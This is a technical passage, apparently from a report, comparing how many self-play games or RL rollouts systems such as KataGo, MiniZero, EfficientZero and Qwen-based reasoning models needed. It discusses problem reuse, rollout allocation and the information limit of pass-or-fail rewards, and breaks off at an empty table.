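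Waiting for the newest network mattered much less. At first, Facebook's machines abandoned unfinished games whenever a new network arrived. Letting the new network take over partway through a game produced games more than five times as fast and did little harm to learning. This saved time but didn't reduce the number of games needed. As with ScaleRL, slightly outdated attempts were still useful for training.

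The games used by Leela Zero, a volunteer project started by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, are harder to count because some of the training data was no longer publicly available by 2020. Even a full count would be a poor guide to how many games an independent run needs. Bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of the run, and the project later trained on some games generated by ELF's networks. Leela Zero's late networks were also much stronger than ELF OpenGo, but they were twice as deep.

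### KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's main run, which lasted 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo started from random play. Wu used small networks first and moved to larger ones as training progressed, so the run shows roughly how strength varied with the number of games played.

| Depth of network | Games played by the end of its use | Wu's description of its strength | Elo relative to ELF OpenGo |
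|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | 0.4 million | Strong or top amateur | −1,276 |
| 10 blocks | 1.0 million | Strong professional | −850 |
| 15 blocks | 2.5 million | Superhuman | −329 |
| 20 blocks | 4.2 million | Superhuman | +76 |

KataGo therefore became superhuman after between 1 and 2.5 million games. AlphaGo Zero had played an estimated 2.5 million when it became stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Becoming superhuman and surpassing AlphaGo Lee are different milestones, but comparing them doesn't suggest that KataGo needed many times fewer games than AlphaGo Zero.

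The final network won between 60% and 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. The whole run took 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF's final model.

| | AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | ELF OpenGo | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 20 million | 4.2 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 1,600 | about 400 on average |
| Total simulations (estimate) | 1.6 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
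| Positions drawn per game | 290 | 150 | 230 |

KataGo recorded 241 million positions, about one for every four moves, so it played roughly a billion moves. By this estimate, it ran about a tenth as many simulations as ELF. Each simulation also took less computation on average, partly because KataGo played its first 2.5 million games with smaller networks.

More than half of KataGo's games were on boards smaller than the standard 19×19. Full-size games were 37.5% of those played in the first two days and 50% after that, or about 2 million in total. A small-board game still gives one outcome, but it takes fewer moves and is probably easier to learn from.

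KataGo may also have had more games decided by the rules than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero resigned an unknown share of its games based on its own estimates. KataGo played every game to the end and scored it by the rules, using less search once the result was clear. Wu found that this took only slightly more computation and gave cleaner training data.

### What each of KataGo's changes saved

Wu trained versions of KataGo in shorter runs of about two days, leaving out one change at a time. The factors in this table show how much more computation each reduced version needed to reach the same strength.

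| Change | Extra computation without it | What the change mainly saves |
|---|---|---|
| Full search on only some moves | 1.37× | Simulations per game |
| Extra search of unlikely moves, removed again before training | 1.25× | Games and simulations |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60× | Games and simulations |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× | Games and simulations |
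| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 1.65× | Games and simulations |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× | Games and simulations |

The last column is inferred, because Wu measured computation, not games. Five of the changes help the network learn more from the same amount of play, so they should reduce games and simulations together. Their factors multiply to 6.6, not far from the nearly fivefold difference in games between ELF and KataGo. The match could be partly luck, because the two systems differed in other ways and multiplying the factors assumes the changes work independently.

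The policy can learn from every searched move, though it learns best from deep searches, while the value estimate has only one final result per game to learn from. Wu therefore gave a quarter of moves a full search of up to 1,000 simulations, stopped the others at 200, and trained only on the fully searched moves. (The limits were 600 and 100 for the first two days.) This allows about 2.5 times as many games as searching every move fully, for the same computation.

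Wu accepted some loss of search to get more results. A laboratory with expensive results would do the opposite and search fully before every experiment.

Predicting the score and ownership would be more useful to a laboratory. The result of a Go game identifies only the winner. If the network must also predict which player ends up owning each point, it can learn from a lost game where on the board its judgement was wrong. Wu suggests doing the same whenever an outcome depends on smaller events that can be measured. A chemist could train a model on a reaction's yield and by-products as well as whether it succeeded, without running another test.

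The Go-specific inputs reduce the number of games needed by giving the network knowledge that people already have. One input marks ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders from a few examples, but ELF OpenGo still made mistakes with them after 20 million games.

### Training with two simulations per move

AlphaZero's search works poorly with very few simulations. The program learns from how often the search tried each move, and if the search tried only a few of the legal moves, those counts may be no better than the network's first guess. Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant, selects moves differently so that even two simulations should improve on that guess on average.

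Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, explain the method:

1. The program adds a random number *g(a)*, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the network's raw score for each move, *logits(a)*. It keeps the *k* moves with the highest totals, which amounts to sampling *k* different moves according to the policy.
2. It searches those moves and repeatedly drops the worse half, so that the better candidates get more simulations.
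3. It plays the remaining move with the highest value of *g(a) + logits(a) + σ(q(a))*, where *q(a)* is the value that the search found and *σ* is an increasing function.
4. It trains the policy on these values instead of visit counts, using the value network's estimate for moves that it didn't search.

With four candidates and eight simulations, for example, the search tries each candidate once, drops two, and tries each of the others twice more.

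MiniZero is a software framework for comparing such algorithms. Its standard board-game run consists of 600,000 games, played in 300 rounds of 2,000 on one machine with four GPUs. Wu and colleagues used it to train AlphaZero with 200 simulations per move, and the Gumbel version with 2 or 16, on 9×9 Go and Othello. After 600,000 games each, AlphaZero was the strongest of the three at both Go and Othello.

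They then gave the three Othello programs equal training time:

| Simulations per move | Games in equal time | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6 million | Strong |
| 16 | 5.6 million | Slightly weaker |
| 2 | 9.7 million | About equal to 200 simulations |

The two-simulation program needed 16 times as many games to match the one with 200 simulations. Both took the same amount of time on a computer. If each game were a real experiment, the 200-simulation program would cost far less to train. This is one comparison in one small game, but it shows that a method can look very efficient when measured by simulations yet need many more game outcomes.

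The timing of search also matters. In another test, Wu and colleagues raised the number of simulations per move from 2 at the start to as many as 200 near the end, while keeping the number of games and the total number of simulations fixed. For most of the run, these programs were weaker than those that used a constant 16 simulations per move, but they then overtook them in both games. Value estimates are poor early in training, so searching with them achieves little. AlphaTensor and KataGo also increased their search as training went on.

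### Learned models and two hours of Atari

All of these Go programs use the exact rules during search. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, instead learns a model of the game. One network turns an observation *o* into an internal state, *s = h(o)*. A second predicts the reward and next state after an action, *(r, s′) = g(s, a)*. A third predicts the policy and value, *(p, v) = f(s)*. The search uses only these predictions to look many moves ahead, without querying the real game.

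MuZero is thus a surrogate learned during the loop. In MiniZero's 200-simulation runs, AlphaZero applied the rules for every look-ahead step, while MuZero used the real game only for moves it played. Both played 600,000 games, so MuZero used fewer steps of the real game but the same number of game outcomes. The difference in steps would be very large if look-ahead required physical experiments.

The surrogate worked well only where its predictions were good. MuZero matched AlphaZero on 9×9 Go but did clearly worse in Othello, perhaps because a single move can flip many pieces and is harder to predict. In *Gravitar*, an Atari game whose surroundings change unpredictably, a version with 2 simulations scored much better than one with 50. Wu and colleagues suspect that the surrogate's errors grew as the search looked further ahead. *Pgx* (Koyamada, Okano and colleagues, 2023) cites a report that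 AlphaZero learns faster than MuZero in chess, so learning a simulator can be wasteful when an exact one exists.

The Atari 100k test measures how well a system learns from a fixed amount of experience, which is 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second the system gets about 1.9 hours of play per game. The test doesn't limit computation between actions, so the system is much like a laboratory that has plenty of computers but can run few experiments.

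EfficientZero, a 2021 extension of MuZero, was the first system to beat the human reference score on this test by both the mean and the median. Its mean was about 190% of the human score, but its median was only a little over 100%, so a few very high scores raised the mean. It made three main changes:

- It trained the learned model to match the state that the real game reached next, which gives the model something to learn from at every step, even when there is no reward.
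- It predicted the total reward over several steps, because the exact frame in which a reward arrives is hard to guess.
- It searched old positions again with the newest network, which improves the training data without any more play.

The earlier DQN system had reached a similar level with 200 million frames, 500 times as many as the test allows. In 2023 a system called BBF also reached about the human level, but without tree search, using a larger network and many updates for each action. Its result suggests that planning with a learned model isn't the only way to reduce the experience needed, and that repeated training on old data can account for much of the reduction. EfficientZero V2 (2024) improved on the original EfficientZero and extended the method to simulated robots.

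The two hours of Atari play can't be compared directly with millions of Go games. Atari games usually award points throughout play, so 100,000 actions produce far more feedback than a single result at the end of each attempt would. The human benchmark for Atari is also a games tester with limited practice, while in Go it was the best players in the world.

MiniZero's own Atari runs used about 15 million frames per game (or 60 million, if each recorded move lasted the usual four frames), compared with 20 billion for the original MuZero. They nearly matched the original scores in 7 of 57 games, including *Pong* and *Boxing*. Most of the original 20 billion frames were probably unnecessary in those 7 games, but the results for the other 50 provide no evidence of this.

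### Where the savings are overstated

MiniZero used 600,000 games, about one-eighth as many as AlphaGo Zero's shorter run, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. MiniZero played on a 9×9 board, which has 81 points instead of 361, and its network had only 3 blocks, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 20. Wu and colleagues measured strength against one of their own partly trained models, not against professionals. Koyamada and colleagues explain that researchers use small boards because training on full-size games takes more computing power than most of them have.

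A fairly even match between two programs also doesn't show how either would do against other opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained to exploit KataGo could beat it, even though it was far stronger than any human in normal play. The same paper reports that KataGo's training had taken 513 GPU-days when it overtook ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and over 15,000 for its latest networks at the time. The KataGo project was still adding stronger networks in April 2026, so its total, like DeepMind's, depends on the chosen stopping point.

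The later teams also started with DeepMind's method and most of its settings. But DeepMind hadn't published the constant that balances promising moves against neglected ones, for example, so Facebook had to test for a good value itself. Wu used informal experiments by Leela Zero's community to decide how much search the policy needed.

KataGo's total of 4.2 million games also leaves out many of the games used in its own research. Each new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one, which added roughly 190,000 games. Wu also tested his changes in ten shorter runs of about two days each. At the main run's early pace, these would together have used around 10 million games, more than twice the 4.2 million. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, attributes the network that matched ELF OpenGo to KataGo's second run, so the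 games from an earlier full run should also be counted.

A team building such a loop for a new kind of experiment would have to budget for all of these tests. It could borrow general techniques, such as predicting intermediate measurements or searching old data again, but would need real results to learn which ones helped.

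## Experiments that vary distinct problems and rollouts per problem

Unlike a Go program, a reasoning model can divide the same number of attempts among a few problems or many, and several experiments since 2025 have compared the two approaches. In some, a small set repeated many times worked about as well as a large one, but in others it did clearly worse. Where repetition worked, it mostly reduced the number of problems and answers researchers had to supply, and rarely the number of rollouts.

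### Repeating smaller sets of problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran the most direct test. They used GRPO to train language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on a collection of over 50,000 mathematics problems. For the reuse test, they fixed the total number of times that training drew a problem and varied the reuse factor τ, which is the number of passes through the set:

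distinct problems × τ = total draws

With 50,000 draws, for example, τ = 1 means 50,000 problems used once each, τ = 25 means 2,000 problems used 25 times, and τ = 100 means 500 problems used 100 times. Each smaller set was a random sample with the same mix of difficulty as the full collection, and every pass went from easy problems to hard ones. The runs therefore had the same number of updates and differed only in how often they repeated each problem.

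Repeating the problems for up to 25 passes did not significantly worsen performance on new ones, but at 100 passes the models clearly overfitted. The harm therefore begins somewhere between 25 and 100 passes, at least for this budget. But the 100-pass run used only a quarter as many problems as the 25-pass run, so the test can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a very small set, and 100 passes over 10,000 problems might do no harm.

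The full training runs counted earlier, which made at most about 18 passes, stayed within the safe range.

Tan and colleagues also measured how quickly errors fell as the amount of training data grew. They fitted the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong, *L*, with

log L = −k(N) log D + E(N), where k(N) = K ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

Here *D* is the number of training problems, *N* is the number of model parameters, and *E(N)* sets the starting level. One fit for the untuned base models gives K = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion. With these values, doubling the data reduces errors by about 3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 9% for a 72-billion-parameter one. Cutting errors by a fifth would take about 5 times as much data for the larger model and about 110 times as much for the smaller one. The choice of starting model can therefore matter far more than whether the problems are new or repeated.

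### Training on a single problem

In the most extreme published case, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on one problem. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems that included this one. The paper attributes all but 8.6 points of the gain to the model learning the expected answer format.

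Each training batch consisted of 128 copies of the single problem. The model attempted each copy eight times, which made 1,024 rollouts per step and about a million over a thousand steps. One problem replaced more than a thousand others, but the model still needed a very large number of verdicts. Finding a suitable problem took more rollouts, because the researchers first trained on the larger set and ranked its problems by how much the model's success rate on each one varied.

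Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, tried a single problem that their model couldn't solve at all. It came from the 2025 AIME and asks for the number of ways to join the 24 corners of a regular polygon in pairs using 12 segments of equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct failed in every one of at least 4,096 attempts, so reinforcement learning would have had no correct answer to reinforce. The experiment had three stages:

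1. Chen and colleagues collected 50 correct solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, and trained the small model to imitate them. It then solved the problem in 7 of 512 attempts.
2. They ran GRPO on this problem alone, with 512 rollouts per step. After 50 steps, or 25,600 rollouts, the model got it right 80% of the time.
3. They wrote a program to compute the answers for polygons with 26, 28 and so on up to 40 corners, and trained on these eight variants with 64 rollouts each per step. After 80 more steps, or about 41,000 rollouts, accuracy on the variants exceeded 80%.

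The model solved some of the variants before it had trained on them, so it had learned more than the answer to one question. But the final 80% was measured on the same eight variants it practised. Chen and colleagues didn't test it on a ninth polygon or check whether the training helped with other kinds of problem. All nine problems follow one template, and solving them took about 67,000 rollouts as well as the 50 borrowed solutions.

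The imitation stage involved a similar trade-off between variety and repetition. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues trained one model on 90 problems with 20 solutions each and another on 1,800 problems with one solution each. The first model solved 11.5% of its training problems on the first attempt, and the second solved 3.8% of its own. Training on several solutions helps a model learn a particular hard problem, but testing each model on its own training problems doesn't show which would do better on new ones.

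A small set of problems doesn't always work. In *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026*, Umapathi (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about ten-minute videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. Imitating larger models raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 81.4% on questions about 70 held-out videos. Adding GRPO afterwards produced no reproducible gain. Umapathi suspects a shortage of suitable problems, since the model had already seen most of the relevant videos during imitation, leaving only about 25 new ones.

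That explanation is plausible, but Umapathi ran no control with more videos. The model already answered about four in five questions correctly, so in many groups every attempt may have been correct, leaving it nothing to learn from. With about 70 test questions, the standard error is nearly five percentage points, so the test could also have missed a modest improvement. The experiments with a single problem suggest that 25 problems can be enough, although those models had much more room to improve.

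### Where more problems kept helping

In *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a quite different result from Tan and colleagues. They trained three models on DAPO-Math, a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, and on subsets each a fifth of its size. The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. All the runs used the same number of rollouts except those in the last column, which used 40% as many. LIMR and DEPO are methods for selecting problems.

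| Model | Before training | Full set | Random fifth | Fifth selected by LIMR | Fifth selected by DEPO | DEPO with 40% of the rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.8 | 61.7 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.3 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.7 | 37.3 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 36.7 | 36.6 |

A random fifth of the problems produced only 39% to 49% of the improvement from the full set, even though the model made just as many attempts. Tan and colleagues had found no significant loss with a random twenty-fifth.

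The difference may come from the problems. Tan and colleagues' collection had already been filtered for duplicates and difficulty. In DAPO-Math, the models got many problems either always right or always wrong, so a random fifth may have contained few useful ones, and the models may have soon mastered those. Tan and colleagues also tested the models on new problems from the same collection, where a narrow training set might do less harm than on the outside tests that Tang and colleagues used. Neither team varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which mattered.

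Wang and colleagues found that task variety also mattered for agents that operate a computer. They trained the smaller of their two models on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, with the same starting point and settings. At any step, the three runs should have made about the same number of attempts, so the runs with fewer tasks repeated each task more often. The run with 12,000 tasks scored highest on OSWorld-Verified and was still improving at the end, while the other two levelled off closer to their starting score of about 53%. Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once each, so chance may account for part of the gap. A small sample of computer tasks may also leave out whole program functions that the test covers, which is less of a risk with one style of mathematics problem.

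They also varied the number of applications and the number of examples, this time training the model to imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 3,000 examples in total, going from 10 applications to 80 gave a modest improvement. Doubling the examples to 6,000 across the same 80 applications gave a much larger one. Wang and colleagues conclude that more examples can't replace a wider range of applications, but testing this would require training on 6,000 examples from only 10 applications, which they didn't do.

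Repeating problems also can't add subjects missing from the set. In Tan and colleagues' runs, training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but had little effect on programming or science, and some of the larger models became worse at logic puzzles. But Tang and colleagues saw gains outside mathematics. Training on the full set raised their first model's scores from 45.9% to 51.6% in science and from 37.0% to 44.7% in programming. That model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which may have helped the training carry over to other subjects.

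### Selecting and adapting problems

A well-chosen fifth of DAPO-Math did almost as well as the whole set. Tang and colleagues' method, DEPO, chooses problems in two steps before training and then keeps choosing during it:

1. It compares the model's internal representations of the problems and picks a subset that is varied but also typical of the whole collection.
2. The model attempts each problem in that subset several times. DEPO then samples mostly problems of medium difficulty, with a smaller number of easy and hard ones.
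3. During training, DEPO skips problems on which the model's recent attempts showed little useful uncertainty. It regularly brings back the 5% that the model has attempted least, in case they have become useful.

Difficulty mattered more than variety when selecting problems before training. When Tang and colleagues left out the difficulty step, the first model's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 50.9% to 47.8%. Leaving out the variety step reduced it only to 50.0%. Problems of medium difficulty gave the fastest early progress, but including harder ones led to better final results.

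The third step is the most relevant to expensive tests because it reduces the number of rollouts. With 40% as many rollouts, the models scored 0.1 to 0.6 points lower than with DEPO's selection alone. Skipping problems at random instead lowered scores by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Tang and colleagues reported the saved version of each model that did best on the five tests, which may inflate all of these scores, but the gap between careful and random skipping is large and appears in all three models.

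The rollout totals leave out the rollouts used to choose the problems. LIMR first trains on the full set and keeps the problems on which the model's progress best matches its overall learning curve. Li, Zou and Liu (2025) report in *LIMR* that training on 1,389 problems selected this way worked better than training on all 8,523. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the fifth of the problems that LIMR selected beat a random fifth but fell well short of the full set. That comparison lists LIMR as using 100% of the rollouts, without counting the earlier training run. DEPO avoids that run but needs attempts at every problem in its first selection. A laboratory could therefore use more experiments to choose problems than it saved.

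Problems don't need to repeat when a program can generate new ones. Zeng and colleagues' adaptive generators draw evenly from a range of difficulty levels and drop the easiest level when the range becomes too wide. In list-sorting problems, for instance, the lists are longer at higher levels.

Many of these generators use problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A program can start from a completed Sudoku grid and hide some of its cells, or differentiate a function and ask the model to recover the original. AlphaTensor's synthetic training pairs used the same idea. With identical training settings, Zeng and colleagues' generators improved a small model by about two percentage points more than the fixed problem set DeepMath-103K. They also found that, even with an unlimited supply of problems, training on more kinds of generator improved performance on 50 kinds that the model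 had never practised.

### More rollouts for each problem

Tan and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per problem, training models with 7 billion parameters on groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32. For a given number of problems, groups of 32 gave the best results, but they used eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4. For a given amount of computation, small groups were better when that amount was low and large groups were better when it was high. Computation grows roughly with the number of rollouts, so the second comparison is more useful to a laboratory that pays for each attempt.

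Chen and colleagues give a theoretical account of this trade-off. For small updates, and under some simplifying assumptions, they derive

gain per rollout = (η ÷ N) μₚ − (η ÷ N)² μₙ

where *η* is the learning rate, *N* is the number of rollouts per problem, and *μₚ* and *μₙ* don't depend on either. The first term is progress in the right direction, and the second is the loss from updates that are too large for the evidence behind them. The gain is greatest when η ÷ N equals μₚ ÷ 2μₙ, and it turns negative at twice that value. Doubling both the rollouts and the learning rate leaves the gain per rollout unchanged. Larger groups therefore don't make each test more valuable, but they allow larger updates and so fewer rounds, which agrees with the earlier results on batch size.

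Hard problems are an exception because small groups often contain no correct answer. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the average number of rollouts that fall in a group with mixed results is

N × [1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ]

For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, ten separate groups of 16 rollouts would contain about 24 useful rollouts out of 160, while one group of 160 would contain about 128. Both plans would produce an average of 1.6 correct answers, so the extra useful rollouts in the larger group are failures that the model can learn from.

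Chen and colleagues tested this with ten problems that their model had failed to solve in 4,000 attempts each. After training it on 920 solutions so that it could sometimes succeed, they compared two ways of using the same total number of rollouts. One gave every problem 80 rollouts per step. The other divided the problems into four groups by difficulty and gave each problem 40, 80 or 160. The second approach solved more problems within 16 attempts, mainly because of two hard problems on which the first failed. It also trained on the four groups separately, so the different numbers of rollouts may not explain the whole improvement.

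### Improvement under random rewards

The main objection to the results from very small sets is that some models improve even when the rewards are meaningless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Correct answer to one problem | 26.0 |
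| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from making the model use an ability it already had. One such ability was reasoning by writing computer code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, a high score after training on one problem doesn't show that the model learned much from the problem.

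The main reply is that the same meaningless rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues also report gains from training a Llama model on a single problem. But their own correction for answer format removes most of the headline gain on MATH-500.

A second explanation is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems in its original training text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for over half of the problems, but for none of the problems in a test published after its release. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement on these, while random and wrong rewards did not.

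Chen and colleagues' polygon problem is harder to explain either way. The 2025 AIME took place after Qwen2.5 was released, and the model had failed the problem in thousands of attempts. But the model learned the method from QwQ-32B's solutions, so the experiment shows that many rollouts can strengthen a skill that imitation has barely established, not that they can discover a new one.

Tan and colleagues' reuse test also relies on Qwen2.5 models. They repeated their measurements of model size and data on Llama 3, where the same formula fitted well, but they don't report repeating the reuse test. Part of the tolerance for 25 passes may therefore be specific to models that need only a little prompting to use what they know. Tang and colleagues' Llama model improved less than half as much when trained on a random fifth of the problems as when trained on all of them. A model for a new experimental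 field would probably have less existing ability for training to bring out, so results from training on one problem or a few don't reliably indicate how many it would need.

### Answer keys and new experiments

In mathematics, someone has to establish the answer to each problem only once, and a program can then mark any number of attempts against it at almost no cost. Building DeepMath-103K took about $1.34 and 1.2 GPU-hours per problem, based on the totals given earlier. Repeating problems spreads those amounts over more rollouts.

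Worked solutions cost more to produce than final answers, so reusing them saves more. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, point out that the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, took about a thousand contributors with graduate degrees, who wrote only brief explanations. Their method, FEST, uses 128 worked solutions and trains on all of them at each of 600 steps, gradually reducing their weight to prevent overfitting. They report that it matched methods that had access to far more solutions. But FEST also trained on about 46,000 other problems with only final answers, and it used about 1.2 million rollouts. It therefore reduces the need for worked solutions but doesn't show that a small set of problems is enough.

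In a laboratory, the number of new experiments needed depends on what kind of answer the model gives. If the model predicts the result of an experiment that someone has already done, researchers can check every rollout against the recorded result. If the model proposes a new compound or a new set of reaction conditions, someone has to test the proposal to find out how good it is, so each rollout needs its own experiment.

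Suppose a model trains on 1,000 problems for ten passes, with 16 rollouts per problem on each pass. It makes

1,000 × 16 × 10 = 160,000 rollouts.

The number of results that someone has to pay for depends on how the rollouts get their marks:

| How rollouts are marked | Rollouts | Answers or experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with an answer key | 160,000 | 1,000 answers |
| Laboratory, a new proposal in every rollout | 160,000 | 160,000 experiments |
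| Laboratory, a choice among 20 fixed candidates per problem | 160,000 | up to 20,000 experiments |

At 1,000 experiments a week, the second case would take just over three years. Replacing the ten passes over 1,000 problems with one pass over 10,000 wouldn't change the number of experiments. Repetition would save money only if each new problem had a set-up cost, such as developing a test for another disease target. When new problems cost little to set up, the results from Tang and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues support using more problems.

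In the third case, the laboratory can test all 20 candidates for a problem once, then grade new attempts by looking up the results. The testing takes at most 20 weeks at the same pace, but the model can choose only candidates that people have already listed, which loses much of the benefit of a generator. A wrong measurement would also produce the same wrong grade every time the model chose that candidate, whereas errors in fresh experiments would partly cancel out.

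A surrogate trained on past experiments could score proposals outside the list, but with less certainty the further they were from anything tested. A system could also learn again from old attempts, which requires no new scoring. *DyJR* (2026) describes a method that stores some of the model's recent correct answers. At each step, the model learns from 4,096 new attempts in the usual way. It also revisits 512 stored answers, and training discourages it from becoming much less likely to produce them. This stops the model from settling too early on one way of solving a problem.

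The stored answers needed no further verdicts. Over 240 steps, they raised a small Qwen3 model's average score across six mathematics tests and three runs of each method from 29.8% to 34.1%. The experiment compares final scores after equal numbers of new rollouts, so it doesn't show how many rollouts the method could save.

Old answers soon became less useful. The best setting discarded them after eight steps, and keeping them for 64 reduced the average to 30.9%. But when the researchers stored only answers to problems that the model always got right, which left fewer to choose from, extending the limit from 8 steps to 32 raised the average from 30.4% to 31.3%. Eight steps would be about two months in a laboratory with one round a week, but a laboratory with few successful experiments might benefit from keeping its results for longer.

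## How much one evaluation can teach: the theory

A pass-or-fail result conveys at most one bit of information, and far less when the result was easy to predict. Ten thousand experiments that succeed 10% of the time convey at most about 4,700 bits, as much as 590 characters of plain text. This limit helps to explain why systems that start with little knowledge use so many evaluations. But it doesn't set a minimum number, because a generator can also use existing text, related problems and its own computation. Computation could in principle replace every evaluation in Go, but it can't supply laboratory facts that nobody has measured.

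### The ceiling on a pass-or-fail result

Information theory measures a result by how surprising it is. An outcome with probability *q* carries log₂(1/q) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. If an experiment succeeds with probability *p*, the average over successes and failures is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Success rate | Most information per result (bits) | Most information in 10,000 results (bits) |
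|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4,690 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 808 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 114 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 0.2 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a test that succeeds 99% of the time is as uninformative as one that succeeds 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 results in 100 are failures, which carry only 0.014 bits each.

The figure of 4,690 bits assumes that nobody can predict which experiments will work. If researchers knew which half of the 10,000 would fail, and the rest each had a 20% chance of working, the results would convey at most 3,610 bits.

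*bits per sample*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses the same formula to explain why self-play works well. A program playing an almost equal opponent wins about half its games, so each result provides close to the maximum of one bit of information, however strong the program becomes. A laboratory can also choose experiments with even odds of success, but they may not be the ones it most wants to succeed.

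A numerical measurement can convey more than one bit. If the true values and the measurement errors both follow bell curves, and the true values vary *r* times as widely as the errors, one measurement conveys ½ log₂(1 + r²) bits. That is 3.3 bits when *r* is 10, so recording a reaction's yield is more informative than recording only whether the yield passed a threshold.

### The argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient

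In *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, John Schulman applied the one-bit limit to reasoning models. In the usual training methods, each rollout contributes the change in weights that would make it more likely, multiplied by its advantage. The model and the rollout determine that change, so only the advantage depends on the verdict. The update therefore can't contain more information about which answers are right than the advantage does. With pass-or-fail rewards, that is about one bit per rollout, regardless of its length.

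By this count, Thinking Machines' own run of 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems supplied at most 320,000 bits, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training supplied at most 5.3 million. If training supplies so little information, adjusting a small number of parameters should be enough to learn it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The smallest version added about 3 million parameters to a model of 8 billion and learned as well from reinforcement learning as full training did. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since a small adjustment might also be enough if the model already had most of the ability.

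Toby Ord compared reinforcement learning with pretraining in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model learning to predict text gets up to 16 bits of information from each token (a word or part of a word) at first, and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a rollout of 10,000 tokens gives at most one bit in total. A task that takes an agent a million tokens therefore gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

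He also explains why this may matter less than it seems. A model may not absorb all the information available in either kind of training, and scoring partial success could raise the limit. A bit of information about whether the model completed its task is also more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment.

Ord calculates information per token because computation is the main cost of training a reasoning model. A laboratory's main cost may be experiments, in which case it should calculate information per experiment instead. Long reasoning before each test reduces the information per token, but it may be worthwhile if it leads to a better test.

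*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that ten training steps can sometimes produce a large improvement. It argues that this is possible because most of the information in text has little to do with any one task, while every verdict bears directly on the task being trained. Such fast improvement requires a starting model that is already close to what the task requires, since learning something like a language from verdicts alone would take far too many bits.

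The essay's author calls the explanation speculative and doesn't test it. The explanation relies partly on the claim that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning. Sheng and colleagues' student model nearly matched the original run by imitating saved rollouts, but those rollouts already reflected the results of millions of evaluations, so this result may be compatible with the claim.

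### Improvement without information from the verifier

The one-bit limit applies to what a model learns from verdicts, not to how much its performance can change, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement under random rewards showed. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested when in a model's development such gains become possible. They trained saved versions of the language model OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, with either correct or random rewards:

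| Saved version | Starting score | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
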